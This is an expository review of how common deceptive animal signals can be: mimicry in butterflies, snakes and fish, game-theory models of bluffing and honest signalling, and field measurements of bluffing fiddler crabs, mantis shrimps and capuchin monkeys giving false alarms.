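Five islands give only ten pairs to compare, though, and the pairs are not independent. The result also departs from the simplest version of the theory, in which mimics spread on every island until they make up the same share of look-alikes. With a limit of 77%, an island with 100 of the model species would have about 330 mimics, and an island with 200 would have about 660. Mimetic females would be a larger share of all females on the second island, but the model species would make up 23% of look-alikes on both. In the Ryukyus, that percentage differed from island to island. Perhaps the disguise has some other disadvantage that grows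 as more females carry it, so it must give better protection to spread further. An older index, which divides the number of the model species by the total number of look-alikes and undisguised females, is closer to what the simple theory predicts and gave correlations of 0.70 to 0.77.

The longest record is of turtle-headed sea snakes (*Emydocephalus annulatus*) in two shallow bays in New Caledonia. The species eats fish eggs and is practically harmless. About 80% of the snakes are black, about 10% have bright black and white bands, and the rest have grey bands that usually darken with age. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, suggest that the banded snakes mimic highly venomous species in the same bays and that the black ones are camouflaged. Over 18 years of surveys, snorkellers caught 1,427 snakes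 a total of 2,673 times. A colour's share of the population tended to fall after years when it was unusually common and to rise after years when it was rare.

This looks like a frequency-dependent balance, but part of the pattern would appear without one. If exactly 10% of the snakes were banded every year and snorkellers caught 50 annually, they would in some years happen to catch eight banded snakes, or 16%, and would most likely catch about five the next year. The banded form would seem to decline although its frequency had not changed. Snorkellers caught a little over half of the resident snakes on average, and few were banded, so chance must account for some of the effect. Darkening with age would add to it, because a year with many grey-banded young would be followed by fewer grey-banded snakes as they darkened.

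The link to mimicry is even less certain. Shine and colleagues did not relate the changes to the number of venomous snakes, the comparison that would distinguish the effect of mimicry from that of rarity alone. The black form showed the same pattern as the banded ones, though it has no model species. Part of this pattern arises because the shares of the three forms must add up to 100%. But when the team used numbers instead of shares, each form's change still depended on its own numbers and not on those of the others. Predators that concentrate on whichever colour is common would explain this at least as well as mimicry does.

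Annual survival didn't differ between the colours either, although the team thinks most selection acts on newborn snakes, before their first capture. Small fish that defend nests in these bays attack black snakes and leave banded ones alone, which supports mimicry. Shine and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

Mimics are also usually rarer than the species they copy, as Bates noticed. For *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* (2017), Aluthwattha, Harrison and colleagues walked transects at 11 sites in Sri Lanka and south-west China and recorded 15,074 butterflies. The three groups of look-alikes they studied included 1,405 butterflies from 16 model species and 61 from 15 mimetic species, so mimics made up 4% of these groups.

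Predators may keep the mimics' share low, but mimics could also be scarce for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of plants for their caterpillars. To separate these explanations, one must know whether attacks increase as mimics become more common. The team examined the wings of 644 butterflies from these groups and found beak marks more often on mimics than on the model species. But adding the abundance of mimics or of model species to their statistical analysis did not improve its predictions of attack rates. The rate of bird attacks on ordinary palatable butterflies at a site was a much better predictor.

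This is evidence against a strong effect of the mimic share in these forests, but not against a limit. Mimics were so rare overall that their share may have varied too little between sites for an effect to be detected, and under most theories protection would be nearly complete at a mimic share of 4% anyway. Beak marks are also an indirect measure, since they record only attacks that the butterfly survived.

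### Fish that imitate cleaners

Aggressive mimicry does more harm to the deceived receiver than Batesian mimicry, in which a deceived predator loses a meal. The bluestriped fangblenny (*Plagiotremus rhinorhynchos*) has the colours of a young bluestreaked cleaner wrasse, a fish that removes parasites from larger fish. Its victims let it come close, and it tears off flesh and scales.

The break-even calculation changes accordingly. Let v be the value of a cleaning and k the cost of a bite. A fish that can't distinguish cleaners from fangblennies gains on average by accepting them while

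(1 − m)v − mk

is above zero, which is true when m is less than v/(v + k). If a bite costs four times what a cleaning is worth, the limit is 20%. In Batesian mimicry a large cost protects the mimics, because the bird pays it when it wrongly ignores the warning. A large cost has the opposite effect here, because the victim pays it when it wrongly trusts the signal. Aggressive mimics that do serious harm should therefore have to be rarer.

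Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, found that on natural coral reefs, as predicted, attacks by fangblennies that mimic cleaner wrasse succeeded more often where the mimics were rarer relative to the wrasse. Frequency-dependent limits on deception therefore do not seem to be limited to warning signals.

Cheney and Côté also found that fangblennies did better on reefs with more potential victims, which the mimic share does not explain. They suggest that where there are more potential victims, each is attacked less often and has fewer chances to learn. If ten fangblennies each make 20 attacks a day on a reef with 200 potential victims, an average fish is attacked every day and can soon learn to be wary. With 2,000 potential victims, it is attacked once every ten days, even if the ratio of fangblennies to cleaners is the same.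 Crowded reefs may also differ in other ways that help fangblennies, and the comparison between reefs cannot rule this out.

Victims can also learn from experience to recognise an impostor. Robertson (2013), in *Who Resembles Whom?*, describes another blenny, *Aspidontus taeniatus*, that copies the same cleaner wrasse. A fish may pose for the blenny and be bitten several times in quick succession before it starts to keep away. Experienced fish can tell the two species apart, and they avoid or attack the blenny. They can still visit real cleaners, so, as with the Costa Rican birds, the deception fails while the honest signal keeps its value.

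### Where the model species is rare or missing

A harmless animal's false warning should not protect it where predators never meet the dangerous species it mimics. David Pfennig and his colleagues tested this with the scarlet kingsnake, a harmless species of the south-eastern United States whose coloured rings resemble those of the deadly eastern coral snake. According to Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, they made 1,200 plasticine snakes and placed them both within the coral snake's range and north of it. *Mimics without models* (Pfennig and Mullen, 2010) reports that carnivorous mammals attacked kingsnake replicas more often outside the range, and that the same pattern held for a second harmless species, which mimics a different coral snake in the south-west. In a later experiment outside the range, ringed replicas were attacked more often than replicas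 without the mimetic pattern, so the rings were a disadvantage there.

These experiments compare places with and without the model species. They show that protection depends on the model's presence, but provide little evidence about how common it must be. One large set of counts suggests that very few models may be enough.

Ries and Mullen (2008), in *A Rare Model Limits the Distribution of its More Common Mimic*, used 29 years of records from an annual North American butterfly count to study the admiral butterfly *Limenitis arthemis*, which has mimetic and non-mimetic forms. The model is the pipevine swallowtail, *Battus philenor*. Mimetic admirals persisted even where the swallowtail was rare and they outnumbered it. At the edge of the swallowtail's range, however, the non-mimetic form replaced them within a short distance.

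This contradicts the idea that mimics must be a minority, but it doesn't contradict the break-even rule, under which even a large majority of mimics can be protected if the model species is harmful enough. Long memories would also help, since a bird that remembers one bad swallowtail for a year needs few reminders. The sudden change at the edge of the range suggests that natural selection maintains the pattern, because interbreeding alone would tend to blur the boundary. But the counts record butterflies, not attacks, so they can't show how well the mimics were protected where the swallowtail was rare, since mimics need only do slightly better than the alternative form to persist.

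Predators may also become more selective when a model species is rare. *Mimicry on the edge* (Harper and Pfennig, 2007) compared Florida, in the middle of the eastern coral snake's range, with southern North Carolina, at its edge. Museum and published records by county gave an average of 2.6 coral snakes per kingsnake in Florida and 0.4 in North Carolina. Such records only roughly reflect living populations, and the researchers used them only to confirm that coral snakes were relatively rarer at the edge.

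Kingsnakes resembled coral snakes more closely in North Carolina, where coral snakes were rarer, than in Florida. A statistical procedure that classified snakes by the amount of red and black on their backs put 35% of the North Carolina snakes in the wrong species, compared with 18% of those from Florida. Signal detection theory predicts this difference, because predators should avoid even poor mimics where the species they copy is common, but only close mimics where it is rare.

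To test whether predators behaved this way, Harper and Pfennig set out 300 plasticine snakes in each state. A third were close copies of a coral snake, a third were poorer copies with more red and less black, and a third were plain brown. In North Carolina, predators attacked 21 of the snakes and avoided only the close copies, which received an average of 12.5% of the attacks on a transect, well below the third expected by chance. Poor copies received 41% and brown snakes 47%.

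The Florida half of the experiment provides much weaker evidence. Predators attacked only nine replicas there. Good and poor copies each received half the attacks on average, which agrees with the prediction that Florida's predators should not discriminate between them. But the brown snakes received no attacks, so the results give no evidence that the rings protected either kind of mimic in the place where protection should be best. Harper and Pfennig suggest that Florida's predators, which live with many venomous species, may avoid snakes in general. With only nine attacks, chance could also have produced the pattern.

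A similar test in Honduras gave a different result. Wilson, Lonsdale and colleagues (2022), in *Predator-based selection and the impact of edge sympatry*, put out clay snakes on a mountain where coral snakes live only at some altitudes. At the edge of the coral snakes' range, replicas with mimetic colours were attacked significantly more often than camouflaged ones. The effect of being outside the range also varied from year to year. Honduras has more species of coral snakes and mimics than the south-eastern United States, and perhaps different predators, so both findings could be correct. The variation between years is a reason for caution about single-season field experiments such as Harper and Pfennig's.

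Many ringed snakes live outside the range of coral snakes, which is puzzling if they suffer there. Pfennig and Mullen examined 12 well-known pairs of mimic and model species among North American butterflies and snakes, and found that in ten pairs the mimic's range extends beyond the model's. About 60% of the scarlet kingsnake's range has no coral snakes, and one probable coral snake mimic lives as far as 1,500 kilometres from its model.

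Some of these animals may be protected in ways that don't depend on a local model species. Turquoise-browed motmots and great kiskadees, two tropical American birds, avoid sticks painted with red, yellow and black rings without having to learn, and this aversion could persist where coral snakes are absent. Migrating birds may bring their caution from places where coral snakes live. The pattern may also help in another way, for example if the rings blur as the snake moves and make it harder to follow.

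Scarlet kingsnakes may also occur where coral snakes don't because the snakes' ranges have changed. Fossils from Nebraska suggest that coral snakes once lived much further north and west than they do now, and genetic evidence suggests that scarlet kingsnakes spread beyond the coral snakes' present range within the last 10,000 years. Kingsnakes from inside that range also continue to breed with those outside it, which keeps supplying the mimetic pattern. Selection may therefore still be changing a population of unprotected mimics, and a count made at one time can't show whether the population is stable.

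Rarity alone may also slow the change, since a few ringed snakes among many plain ones can escape notice without deceiving predators. Pfennig and Mullen point out that in populations of coral snake mimics outside the coral snakes' range, the mimetic forms are much rarer than the others. Selection is still eroding the pattern there. Scarlet kingsnakes outside the range have more red and less black on their backs, even though better mimics keep arriving from the south.

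## Must most signals be honest for deception to persist?

Under a common rule about animal signals, a signal that lasts must be honest on average, because receivers respond only if responding benefits them. Mimetic admiral butterflies seem to break this rule because they can outnumber the swallowtail they copy. Webster (2018) notes that even where failing to respond is costly, selection will lead receivers to ignore a signal that becomes too unreliable. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) disagree in *A general signalling theory*, arguing that a signal need not be honest to persist, "not even on average".

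Part of the disagreement is over what "honest on average" means. It can mean that a signal is true more often than false, or that it is informative enough for receivers to gain by heeding it. Suppose that 70% of the brightly coloured insects in a wood are edible, and 95% of the dull ones. Most bright insects then carry a false warning, but a bright insect is still six times as likely as a dull one to be defended. A bird that gains from attacking only when the chance of an insect being edible is above 80% should eat the dull insects and avoid the bright ones. The warning is therefore honest on average only in the second sense.

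A signal can also be informative without being worth heeding. If 85% of the bright insects were edible, they would still be more dangerous than the dull ones, but the same bird would do best to eat both.

### The handicap principle and its cheats

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are reliable because they are costly, an idea known as the handicap principle. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, turned it into a formal model in which males differ in a quality that females cannot see, and each male's level of advertising can depend on his own quality.

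These males stay honest because growing a long tail harms sickly males more than healthy ones. Suppose a long tail brings a peacock extra matings worth 10, and the harm from growing one is 6 for a healthy male and 12 for a sickly one, because predators catch the sickly male more easily. The healthy male gains 4 overall and the sickly male loses 2. Only healthy males therefore grow long tails, so peahens can rely on a long tail as a sign of health.

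Later formal models showed that animals with conflicting interests can signal honestly without waste, contrary to Grafen's conclusion. In the example, the healthy male could lose nothing by signalling and the sickly male would still lose 2 by copying him. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out in *Honest signalling made simple* that the penalty a cheat would face deters cheating, whether or not honest signallers lose anything. The face markings of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, which indicate fighting ability, probably take very few resources to produce, but other wasps are more aggressive towards a poor fighter with a good fighter's markings.

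Grafen's main formal model contains no cheats, because the cost of advertising depends only on quality. He then considered males whose advertising cost is unusually low for their quality. They would advertise as much as better males, and females would have to treat the two alike. He argued that such cheats can persist as long as signalling stays honest "on average", and described them as imposing "a kind of tax" on the signal's meaning.

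In Batesian mimicry, one of his examples, Grafen took average honesty to mean that bright prey must be nastier, on average, than dull prey. The insects in the wood meet this condition even though most of the bright ones are edible. But Grafen also wrote that the incidence of cheating must be low, which does not follow from this condition, and suggested that the animals that gain by cheating might be a minority.

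He also asked why all edible insects don't become bright. He answered that brightness is a disadvantage in other parts of the animal's life, for instance because some predators ignore the warning or can eat defended prey safely. An edible species gains from bright colours only if much of the danger it faces comes from predators that heed the warning. If he is right, the number of mimics depends partly on how many edible species are in that position, and not only on how quickly protection weakens as mimics spread.

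In 1993 Johnstone and Grafen formally demonstrated average honesty using a Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one animal can ask another for something it needs and the other decides whether to give it up. At the equilibrium they found, most signallers are honest and a small minority cheat. Their result is among the most cited on dishonest signalling, according to *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game?* (2009), which re-examined the game with computer simulations of evolution. The result shows that such an equilibrium is possible, but it does not rule out one with many more cheats.

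The simulations also produced a second stable outcome, in which nobody signals and every donor gives. Players do better in this outcome than in the partly dishonest balance, and populations that started with random behaviour were far more likely to reach it.

### When cheating is cheap

Suppose a long tail reduces a sickly peacock's fitness by 8 instead of 12. If peahens accepted every long-tailed male, he would gain 2 by growing one, and so would every other sickly male. But if peahens accept only 80% of long-tailed males, a long tail brings him an average benefit of 8, which equals the loss, so he does equally well with or without it. Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium, in which high-quality animals always signal, low-quality animals sometimes do, and receivers sometimes respond.

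The proportion of false signals depends on what receivers stand to gain or lose. The mixture of honest and false signals lasts only if peahens also do equally well by accepting or refusing a long-tailed male, since otherwise they would accept all of them or none. If a peahen gains 1 by accepting a healthy male and loses 3 by accepting a sickly one, compared with moving on, she does equally well either way when a quarter of long tails are false. If she gains 3 and loses 1, this happens when three-quarters are false. In a population with 20 healthy males, all long-tailed, and 80 sickly ones, 60 of the sickly males would then have long tails.

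Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* reports that Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed that a mix of honest and dishonest signalling can be stable whether signalling reduces fitness a lot or a little, and that simulated populations can evolve to reach this mix. This might explain begging in birds. In most species begging barely reduces a chick's fitness, so the handicap principle doesn't explain why a well-fed chick would keep quiet. In the researchers' formal model, hungry chicks always beg, well-fed chicks sometimes beg, and parents sometimes refuse to feed a begging chick.

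Zollman told the magazine that a long-tailed peacock in such a population is more likely to be of high quality than low. That holds for the first pair of stakes in the calculation above, but not for the second. Evidence from real animals is hard to interpret. Blue-footed boobies can ignore a begging chick for up to 20 minutes before feeding it, but Hugh Drummond, who studies them, notes that they may only be waiting until the food is ready to regurgitate.

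At a hybrid equilibrium, cheating cancels the signal's entire benefit to receivers. A peahen that accepts long-tailed males does no better on average than one that refuses them all, just as a bird at the break-even mimic share gains nothing by avoiding look-alikes. In contests between rivals, however, bluffing can stop spreading while the signal still benefits those that heed it.

### Bluffing before a fight

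Magnus Enquist devised a simple game of this kind in 1985. Two animals want the same thing. Each is either strong or weak and knows its own strength but not its rival's. Each first gives one of two signals, "strong" or "weak", and producing either signal does not itself reduce fitness. Then each animal flees, attacks, or waits and attacks only if the other stays.

If both animals signal honestly, two strong animals fight each other, as do two weak ones, and a weak animal flees from a strong one. Enquist showed that this honest strategy can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative does better once everyone uses it. A weak animal that signals "strong" frightens off other weak animals, but it also provokes strong ones to attack. Grafen noted that the signal is therefore costly to use, and more so for weak animals, even though it is free to make. Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling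 of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, also found that cost-free signals of fighting ability can be stable.

Honesty survives in this game only if bluffers suffer enough when strong rivals attack them. In 2000, Számadó showed that honest and bluffing weak animals can also coexist. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 20% of animals are strong and the prize is worth 4. Weak animals meet rivals at random and either signal honestly or bluff.

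An honest weak animal flees from any rival that signals "strong" and gets nothing. If it meets another honest weak animal, they fight, and each wins half the time. The fight lowers each animal's payoff by 2, so the average payoff is again zero.

A bluffer is a weak animal that signals "strong". It wins 4 when it meets an honest weak animal, which flees. When it meets a strong animal, it loses 2 escaping. When it meets another bluffer, both flee and neither gets the prize.

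If a fraction x of weak animals bluff, honest weak animals make up 0.8(1 − x) of all rivals, and the average return from bluffing is

0.8(1 − x) × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 − 3.2x.

The bluffer's return equals the honest animal's return of zero when x is 0.875. If fewer than 87.5% of weak animals bluff, bluffing brings a higher return than honesty and spreads. If more do, bluffers meet too few honest weak rivals to make up for their losses against strong rivals, and honesty spreads. The result is the same whether seven in eight weak animals always bluff or each bluffs seven times in eight.

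At this balance, 20 of every 100 animals are strong, 70 are weak and bluff, and 10 are weak and signal honestly. Of the 90 that signal "strong", 70 are bluffing, so about 78% of these signals are false.

A weak animal may still do best to believe these signals. Suppose it challenges every rival that signals "strong". Bluffers give way, so 70 of the 90 challenges bring a prize of 4, or 280 in all. The other 20 lead to a fight with a truly strong animal. If it loses more than 14 in each of these fights, its total losses exceed 280 and it does better to flee every time. This is the c/(b + c) limit again, with b = 4 for challenging a bluffer and c = 14 for challenging a strong rival.

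The example requires that a bluffer lose only 2 when a strong rival attacks, because it runs at once, while an animal that stays to fight loses more than 14. This difference seems plausible if the prize is a single meal and the fight could end in serious injury. If an animal that stayed to fight lost only 10, challenging would be worthwhile once more than 71% of the signals were false, and weak animals would start to call bluffs before bluffing reached 87.5%.

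The balance shifts when a caught bluffer suffers more.

| Loss to a bluffer that meets a strong rival | Weak animals that bluff | "Strong" signals that are false | Heeding pays if fighting a strong rival costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 78% | 14 |
| 8 | 50% | 67% | 8 |
| 12 | 25% | 50% | 4 |
| 14 | 12.5% | 33% | 2 |

At a loss of 16 or more, bluffing never starts, which is Enquist's honest outcome. Most "strong" signals are true when the loss is between 12 and 16, and most are false when it is below 12. The animals' behaviour does not change abruptly when the share of true signals falls below 50%, because a weak animal changes its response only when fleeing is no longer its best option.

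### Do such mixtures evolve?

Populations may never reach a mixture of honest and cheating animals, even if it would be stable once it existed. Szalai and Számadó tested this in 2009 by simulating populations of animals that played Enquist's game with eight possible strategies. Several combinations of honest and cheating animals evolved. In 2013 Helgesen and colleagues objected that eight strategies were too few and that the payoffs differed from those in earlier versions of the game. They ran their own simulations with the full range of strategies and found no equilibrium in which some animals cheated and others were honest.

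The two groups had changed several things at once, so it was unclear which changes mattered. Számadó published new simulations in 2017 to separate their effects. An animal in the game has two possible signals and three possible responses to each signal it sees, which makes 18 strategies for weak animals and 18 for strong ones, and he allowed all 36. He took 3,000 combinations of payoffs from the regions where signalling had evolved in the 2009 study, added those that Helgesen and colleagues had used, and ran the game with each group's scoring rules.

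The starting population had a large effect. Most populations that started with a random mixture of all 36 strategies ended with no signalling under either set of rules. When they started with the original eight, honest and partly dishonest populations both evolved often, even though mutation could still produce the other 28. Changing the scoring rules made partly dishonest populations rarer but never eliminated them. To reproduce the near absence of signalling that Helgesen and colleagues found, he had to adopt their strategies, starting populations, scoring rules and range of payoffs together.

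The scoring rules differed most in contests where both rivals flee. In Hurd's version of the game, the two share the prize. With that rule, a bluffer in the example above would get 2 instead of nothing from meeting another bluffer. All weak animals would then bluff, so every animal would signal "strong" and the signal would carry no information. But if a caught bluffer lost 12 instead of 2, half of the weak animals would bluff and half would be honest. So the rule changes which payoffs allow a mixture of bluffing and honesty, but some payoffs still do, much as in Számadó's simulations.

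His result is a fair answer to the claim that no mixture can evolve. It is weaker evidence that mixtures are common in nature, because he drew most of his payoffs from regions already known to favour signalling. He also argues that random starting populations are unrealistic, since signals probably evolve from behaviour that already carries some information, such as the first movements of an attack. But the conditions that prevented mixed populations also tended to prevent honest ones, so they give no special reason to expect surviving signals to be mostly true.

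### Several listeners, or none that can be trusted

In Enquist's model, animals signal to one rival at a time, but many real signals are public. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) presents a formal model in which signallers deceive at an appreciable rate and listeners still keep some belief in the signals. According to The New York Times (2006), the model does this by giving each signaller two listeners instead of one. Honesty may be the best policy towards one listener, while the other could use the same honest signal against the signaller.

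A second listener can help deception persist. In an invented case much simpler than theirs, a bird's alarm calls reach both its mate and a rival. If the rival flees from a false alarm, it drops food worth 3 units to the caller. The caller loses 1 unit with each false alarm because its mate also hides and stops feeding. False alarms therefore benefit the caller on average as long as the rival flees more than a third of the time. If they become so frequent that the rival flees less often than that, the caller loses more than it gains, and false alarms decline. True alarms continue throughout because they protect the mate, so the rival can go on responding to a signal that is only partly honest.

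Some animals avoid the problem by sending different signals to different receivers. A courting male cuttlefish (*Sepia plangon*) can show male patterns on the side of his body facing a female and female patterns on the side facing a rival male.

The balance may disappear if no receiver gives the sender a reason to be truthful. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) analysed a game in which a sender sees a coin toss and reports the result. The receiver wins if it gets the answer right, and the sender wins if the receiver gets it wrong. Lying spreads when more than half of receivers believe the reports, and disbelief spreads when more than half of senders lie. In a very large population, the shares of liars and believers therefore circle around one half without settling there. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each role, which may leave only liars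 and believers.

Liars are the majority for part of each cycle in this game, so receivers can keep believing mostly false reports for a while. Vieira and Fontanari suggest that a variant could represent Batesian mimicry, but the supply of true signals is more stable there because a poisonous butterfly does not become harmless when birds start to avoid its colours. In the coin game, liars start to replace honest senders as soon as most receivers believe the reports.

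### Trade-offs instead of handicaps

Számadó and colleagues cite the possibility of widespread cheating as one reason to abandon the handicap principle. They complain that its supporters have treated cheating as rare and marginal, although mimicry and other false signals abound. They would replace the theory of costly signals with one based on trade-offs, in which an animal can gain more of one thing only by giving up some of another.

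In this theory, a signal is honest if a low-quality animal would lose more than it gains by exaggerating, while a high-quality animal gets a better return from the same effort. If the sickly peacock lost only 6 by growing a long tail, as the healthy one does in the first example, the healthy male's loss would stay the same, but both would grow one.

Deception becomes possible when animals of different quality face the same trade-off. If a wing pattern burdens an edible butterfly no more than a toxic one, both can have it. Számadó and colleagues therefore predict that false signals will be as much of a burden to produce as true ones. They also expect animals to exaggerate when a trade-off disappears. An animal near death has little future left to protect, so it may put more into courtship than its condition would otherwise allow. Many studies support this last prediction, but not all do.

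Their main experimental evidence comes from a game that Számadó and others ran with human players in 2022. The experimenters randomly assigned each signaller "high" or "low" quality, and signallers could send a strong or weak request for a resource that a receiver could give or refuse. For high-quality players, the strong request cost money in some versions, was free in others, and earned money in the rest. The experimenters also varied whether a strong request involved no trade-off, the same trade-off for everyone, or a worse one for low-quality players. Requests were honest in every version where low-quality players had the worse trade-off, even when the strong request earned high-quality players money, but charging for the strong request did not produce honesty without that difference in trade-offs.

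This is good evidence against the idea that a signal must be costly to be believed. It is weaker evidence about animals, because the experimenters set the payoffs and the players only had to respond to them. The experiment also tested when people are honest, not how many false signals a receiver will tolerate.

The theory is similarly better at explaining which animals can cheat than how many will. If colourful wings are no greater burden to edible butterflies than to toxic ones, another disadvantage, such as weaker protection when mimics are common, must keep some edible species from becoming mimics. Grafen instead expects bright colours to be generally less of a burden to defended species, with mimics as the exceptions. Measuring how much bright colours harm mimics, and how much they would harm edible species that have stayed dull, would help distinguish the two explanations.

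Chisausky and colleagues defend a more modest version of the older theory. They agree that the universal principle is false, because not every honest signal is a handicap. But they argue that a signal can still be honest because low-quality animals lose more by sending it, and that honest animals may also lose a lot by sending it. They regard this as one possibility among several, and leave it to field biologists to find out how common it is. Both sides accept that honesty depends on whether a cheat would lose more than it gained, but they disagree about whether "costly signalling" is still a useful name for this.

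### What defenders of average honesty can reply

Defenders can fully accept the bluffing example. Chisausky and colleagues require only that receivers benefit on average from heeding a signal, and a weak animal that flees from "strong" rivals does benefit if the harm from fighting a strong one exceeds 14. The signal is also informative, because a rival that signals "strong" has a 22% chance of being strong, while one that signals "weak" has none. It does not clearly meet even Számadó and colleagues' definition of a dishonest signal, which is one not reliably correlated with what it stands for.

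This reply keeps the rule but changes what many readers would take it to mean. In ordinary speech, a signal that is false 78% of the time is not honest on average. If "honest" only means that receivers gain more than they lose by heeding the signal, we can infer little from the rule about how common deceivers can be until someone has measured those gains and losses. The rule is also nearly true by definition, since selection should remove any response that does receivers more harm than good. It can still fail for a time if receivers have not yet adapted to a new deceiver, or meet it too seldom for selection to have much effect.

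For receivers to benefit on average from responding, far more than a majority of signals may also have to be true, as with the fish that fangblennies bite. Anglerfish, which attract prey with a worm-like lure, are a more extreme case. Grafen does not call the lure a signal, because real worms gain nothing by being recognised, and Chisausky and colleagues also exclude it, but the prey face the same kind of choice. If death harms a fish 999 times as much as eating a worm benefits it, the fish should stay away even when 99% of the worm-like objects it meets are real worms.

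## How often do animals bluff their own kind, and how do deceivers avoid being ignored?

In theory, honest signallers and bluffers can coexist stably with bluffers making up anything from a few per cent to a large majority. Real rates are harder to establish, because an observer has to know both what an animal signalled and whether it was true. Biologists have measured them mainly where the truth is easy to check, as with a weak claw, a soft shell, or an alarm call when no predator is near.

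### Weak claws and soft shells

A male fiddler crab has one greatly enlarged claw, which he waves at rivals and uses to fight. If he loses it, he grows another of similar size, but the new claw has less room for muscle and lacks the teeth and bumps of the original. Patricia Backwell and her colleagues found in 2000 that in *Uca annulipes* a regrown claw never regains its original quality, even after several moults. Other crabs cannot tell the two kinds apart by sight, so a regrown claw can deter rivals just as an original does, despite being weaker.

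Researchers measure this kind of bluffing by counting the males with regrown claws. *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, a summary of work by Simon Lailvaux, Leeann Reaney and Backwell (2008), reports that about 7% of males in a population of *Uca mjoebergi* had them. Counts in other populations and species range from 10% to 45%, so even at the top of that range, most large claws are as strong as they look.

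These counts do not show that sceptical rivals limit bluffing. A crab does not choose to lose its claw, and *U. annulipes* cannot grow a strong one back, so the share of males with weak claws depends first on how often males lose a claw and survive. If 40% of surviving males have lost a claw, 40% will have weak claws whether or not their rivals are fooled.

A crab has more choice in how he uses the claw. *Fighting with an unreliable weapon* reports that *Uca lactea* males with regrown claws behaved aggressively but surrendered when a fight escalated, much like the bluffers in Enquist's game. They also chose smaller opponents, and opponents whose large claw was on the other side, because crabs with large claws on the same side can grip each other tightly. In *Crabs will fake it to avoid a fight, research finds* (2012), Candice Bywater of the University of Queensland reports that more male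 fiddler crabs bluff when they are less likely to get caught. So the share of weak claws in a population may differ a good deal from the share a rival meets in fights.

Rivals sometimes test the claw instead of judging it by length. One *U. lactea* male with an original claw drove a resident from his burrow although the resident's regrown claw was 42.7% longer. The more often males test claws, the less a male gains from having a long, weak one.

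Mantis shrimps of the genus *Gonodactylus* bluff after they moult. They defend the cavities they live in with club-shaped limbs, but their shells stay soft for four to ten days after a moult, and during that time they cannot hurt a hard-shelled intruder. In 1983, Steger and Caldwell let an animal settle in a cavity in a 30-centimetre arena and then added a hard-shelled intruder (summarised in Mykietiak 2010, *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*). Newly moulted residents spread their clubs in a threat display in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19, and tended to attack instead. If the intruder called the bluff, the soft resident always fled.

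A soft mantis shrimp bluffs about 88% of the time, but the share of threats that are false also depends on how many residents are soft. The same figures imply that about 18% of threats are false if 5% of residents are soft at any moment, and about 51% if 20% are.

In either case, a resident that threatens is more likely to be soft than one that does not, because hard-shelled residents mostly attack without warning. An intruder may still be right to retreat if most residents are hard-shelled and a blow from one would injure it badly. But then it retreats because an occupied cavity is dangerous, and the display gives it no extra reason to leave. There were fewer than 20 trials of each kind, all in a small arena, so the proportions in the wild could be quite different.

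### False alarms over food

Alarm calls allow higher rates of deception. In 1986 Charles Munn reported that two South American birds, the white-winged shrike-tanager and the bluish-slate antshrike, give false alarm calls when competing for food. The call distracts the competitor, which may let the caller reach the food first. *Monkeys crying wolf?* (Wheeler 2009) cites Munn's study and Anders Møller's 1988 work on great tits as evidence that false alarms can outnumber true ones and still regularly make listeners react.

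Wheeler tested for the same behaviour in wild tufted capuchin monkeys in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. He hung wooden platforms from trees, put pieces of banana on them, and followed one monkey at a time until the group had eaten everything. He was interested in the "hiccup", a call that capuchins give two or more times in quick succession when they see a cat or a snake.

He counted a burst of hiccups as a false alarm only if he could find no other explanation for it. He excluded bursts when the caller could have mistaken a nearby animal for a predator, was watching the ground or running for cover, or had been attacked, and when another monkey had called in the previous minute.

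In 45 hours of observation, Wheeler recorded 60 bursts of hiccups. Fifteen were responses to other monkeys' alarms and 16 to aggression. Of the remaining 29, four were reactions to a possible predator and 25 were false alarms, so 86% of the alarms not prompted by another monkey were false. The group was competing for piles of bananas, where Wheeler had already noticed that the monkeys called far more often than elsewhere. The share of false alarms would be lower over a whole day in the forest.

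Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of the 25 false alarms. Among the animals observed at least 20 times, seven of the eight subordinates gave one in their first 20 trials, and none of the four dominants did. Callers were within two metres of a platform in 20 of the 25 cases, though they spent only 43% of their time that close. False alarms were also more common when the food was on fewer platforms, which made it easier for dominant monkeys to keep it to themselves. Contrary to one prediction, the monkeys did not call more when there was less food.

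Ten of the 25 false alarms made at least one neighbour flee, and in seven of those cases (28% of all the false alarms) the caller probably got more to eat.

The pattern among callers suggests that deception is limited partly because many individuals would have little use for a false call, even if listeners believed every one. A dominant monkey can take food by force, so it has no need to lie. Similarly, Møller's great tits gave no false alarms when they could easily displace all the birds around them.

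A monkey can deceive others in this way without understanding what they believe. Biologists call a signal functionally deceptive if it is false and the sender benefits from the response, whatever goes on in the sender's mind. Wheeler suggests that a capuchin may have called once near food, seen others run, eaten, and learned the association. Or subordinates may call because they are under stress, as captive capuchins with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol do. If listeners became sceptical and stopped responding, a monkey that had learned to call for food would call less, while a stressed one might go on.

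### Why listeners keep fleeing

A listener that ignores alarms saves some food but risks its life, so by the break-even rule it should heed them even if a large majority are false. Suppose that a monkey loses one unit of food by fleeing, whether or not there is a predator, and the equivalent of 100 units on average by ignoring a real predator, allowing for the chance that it survives. The monkey should then keep heeding alarms unless more than 99% are false. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, use the term "adaptive gullibility" for this behaviour, in which a receiver responds so readily that it often responds in error.

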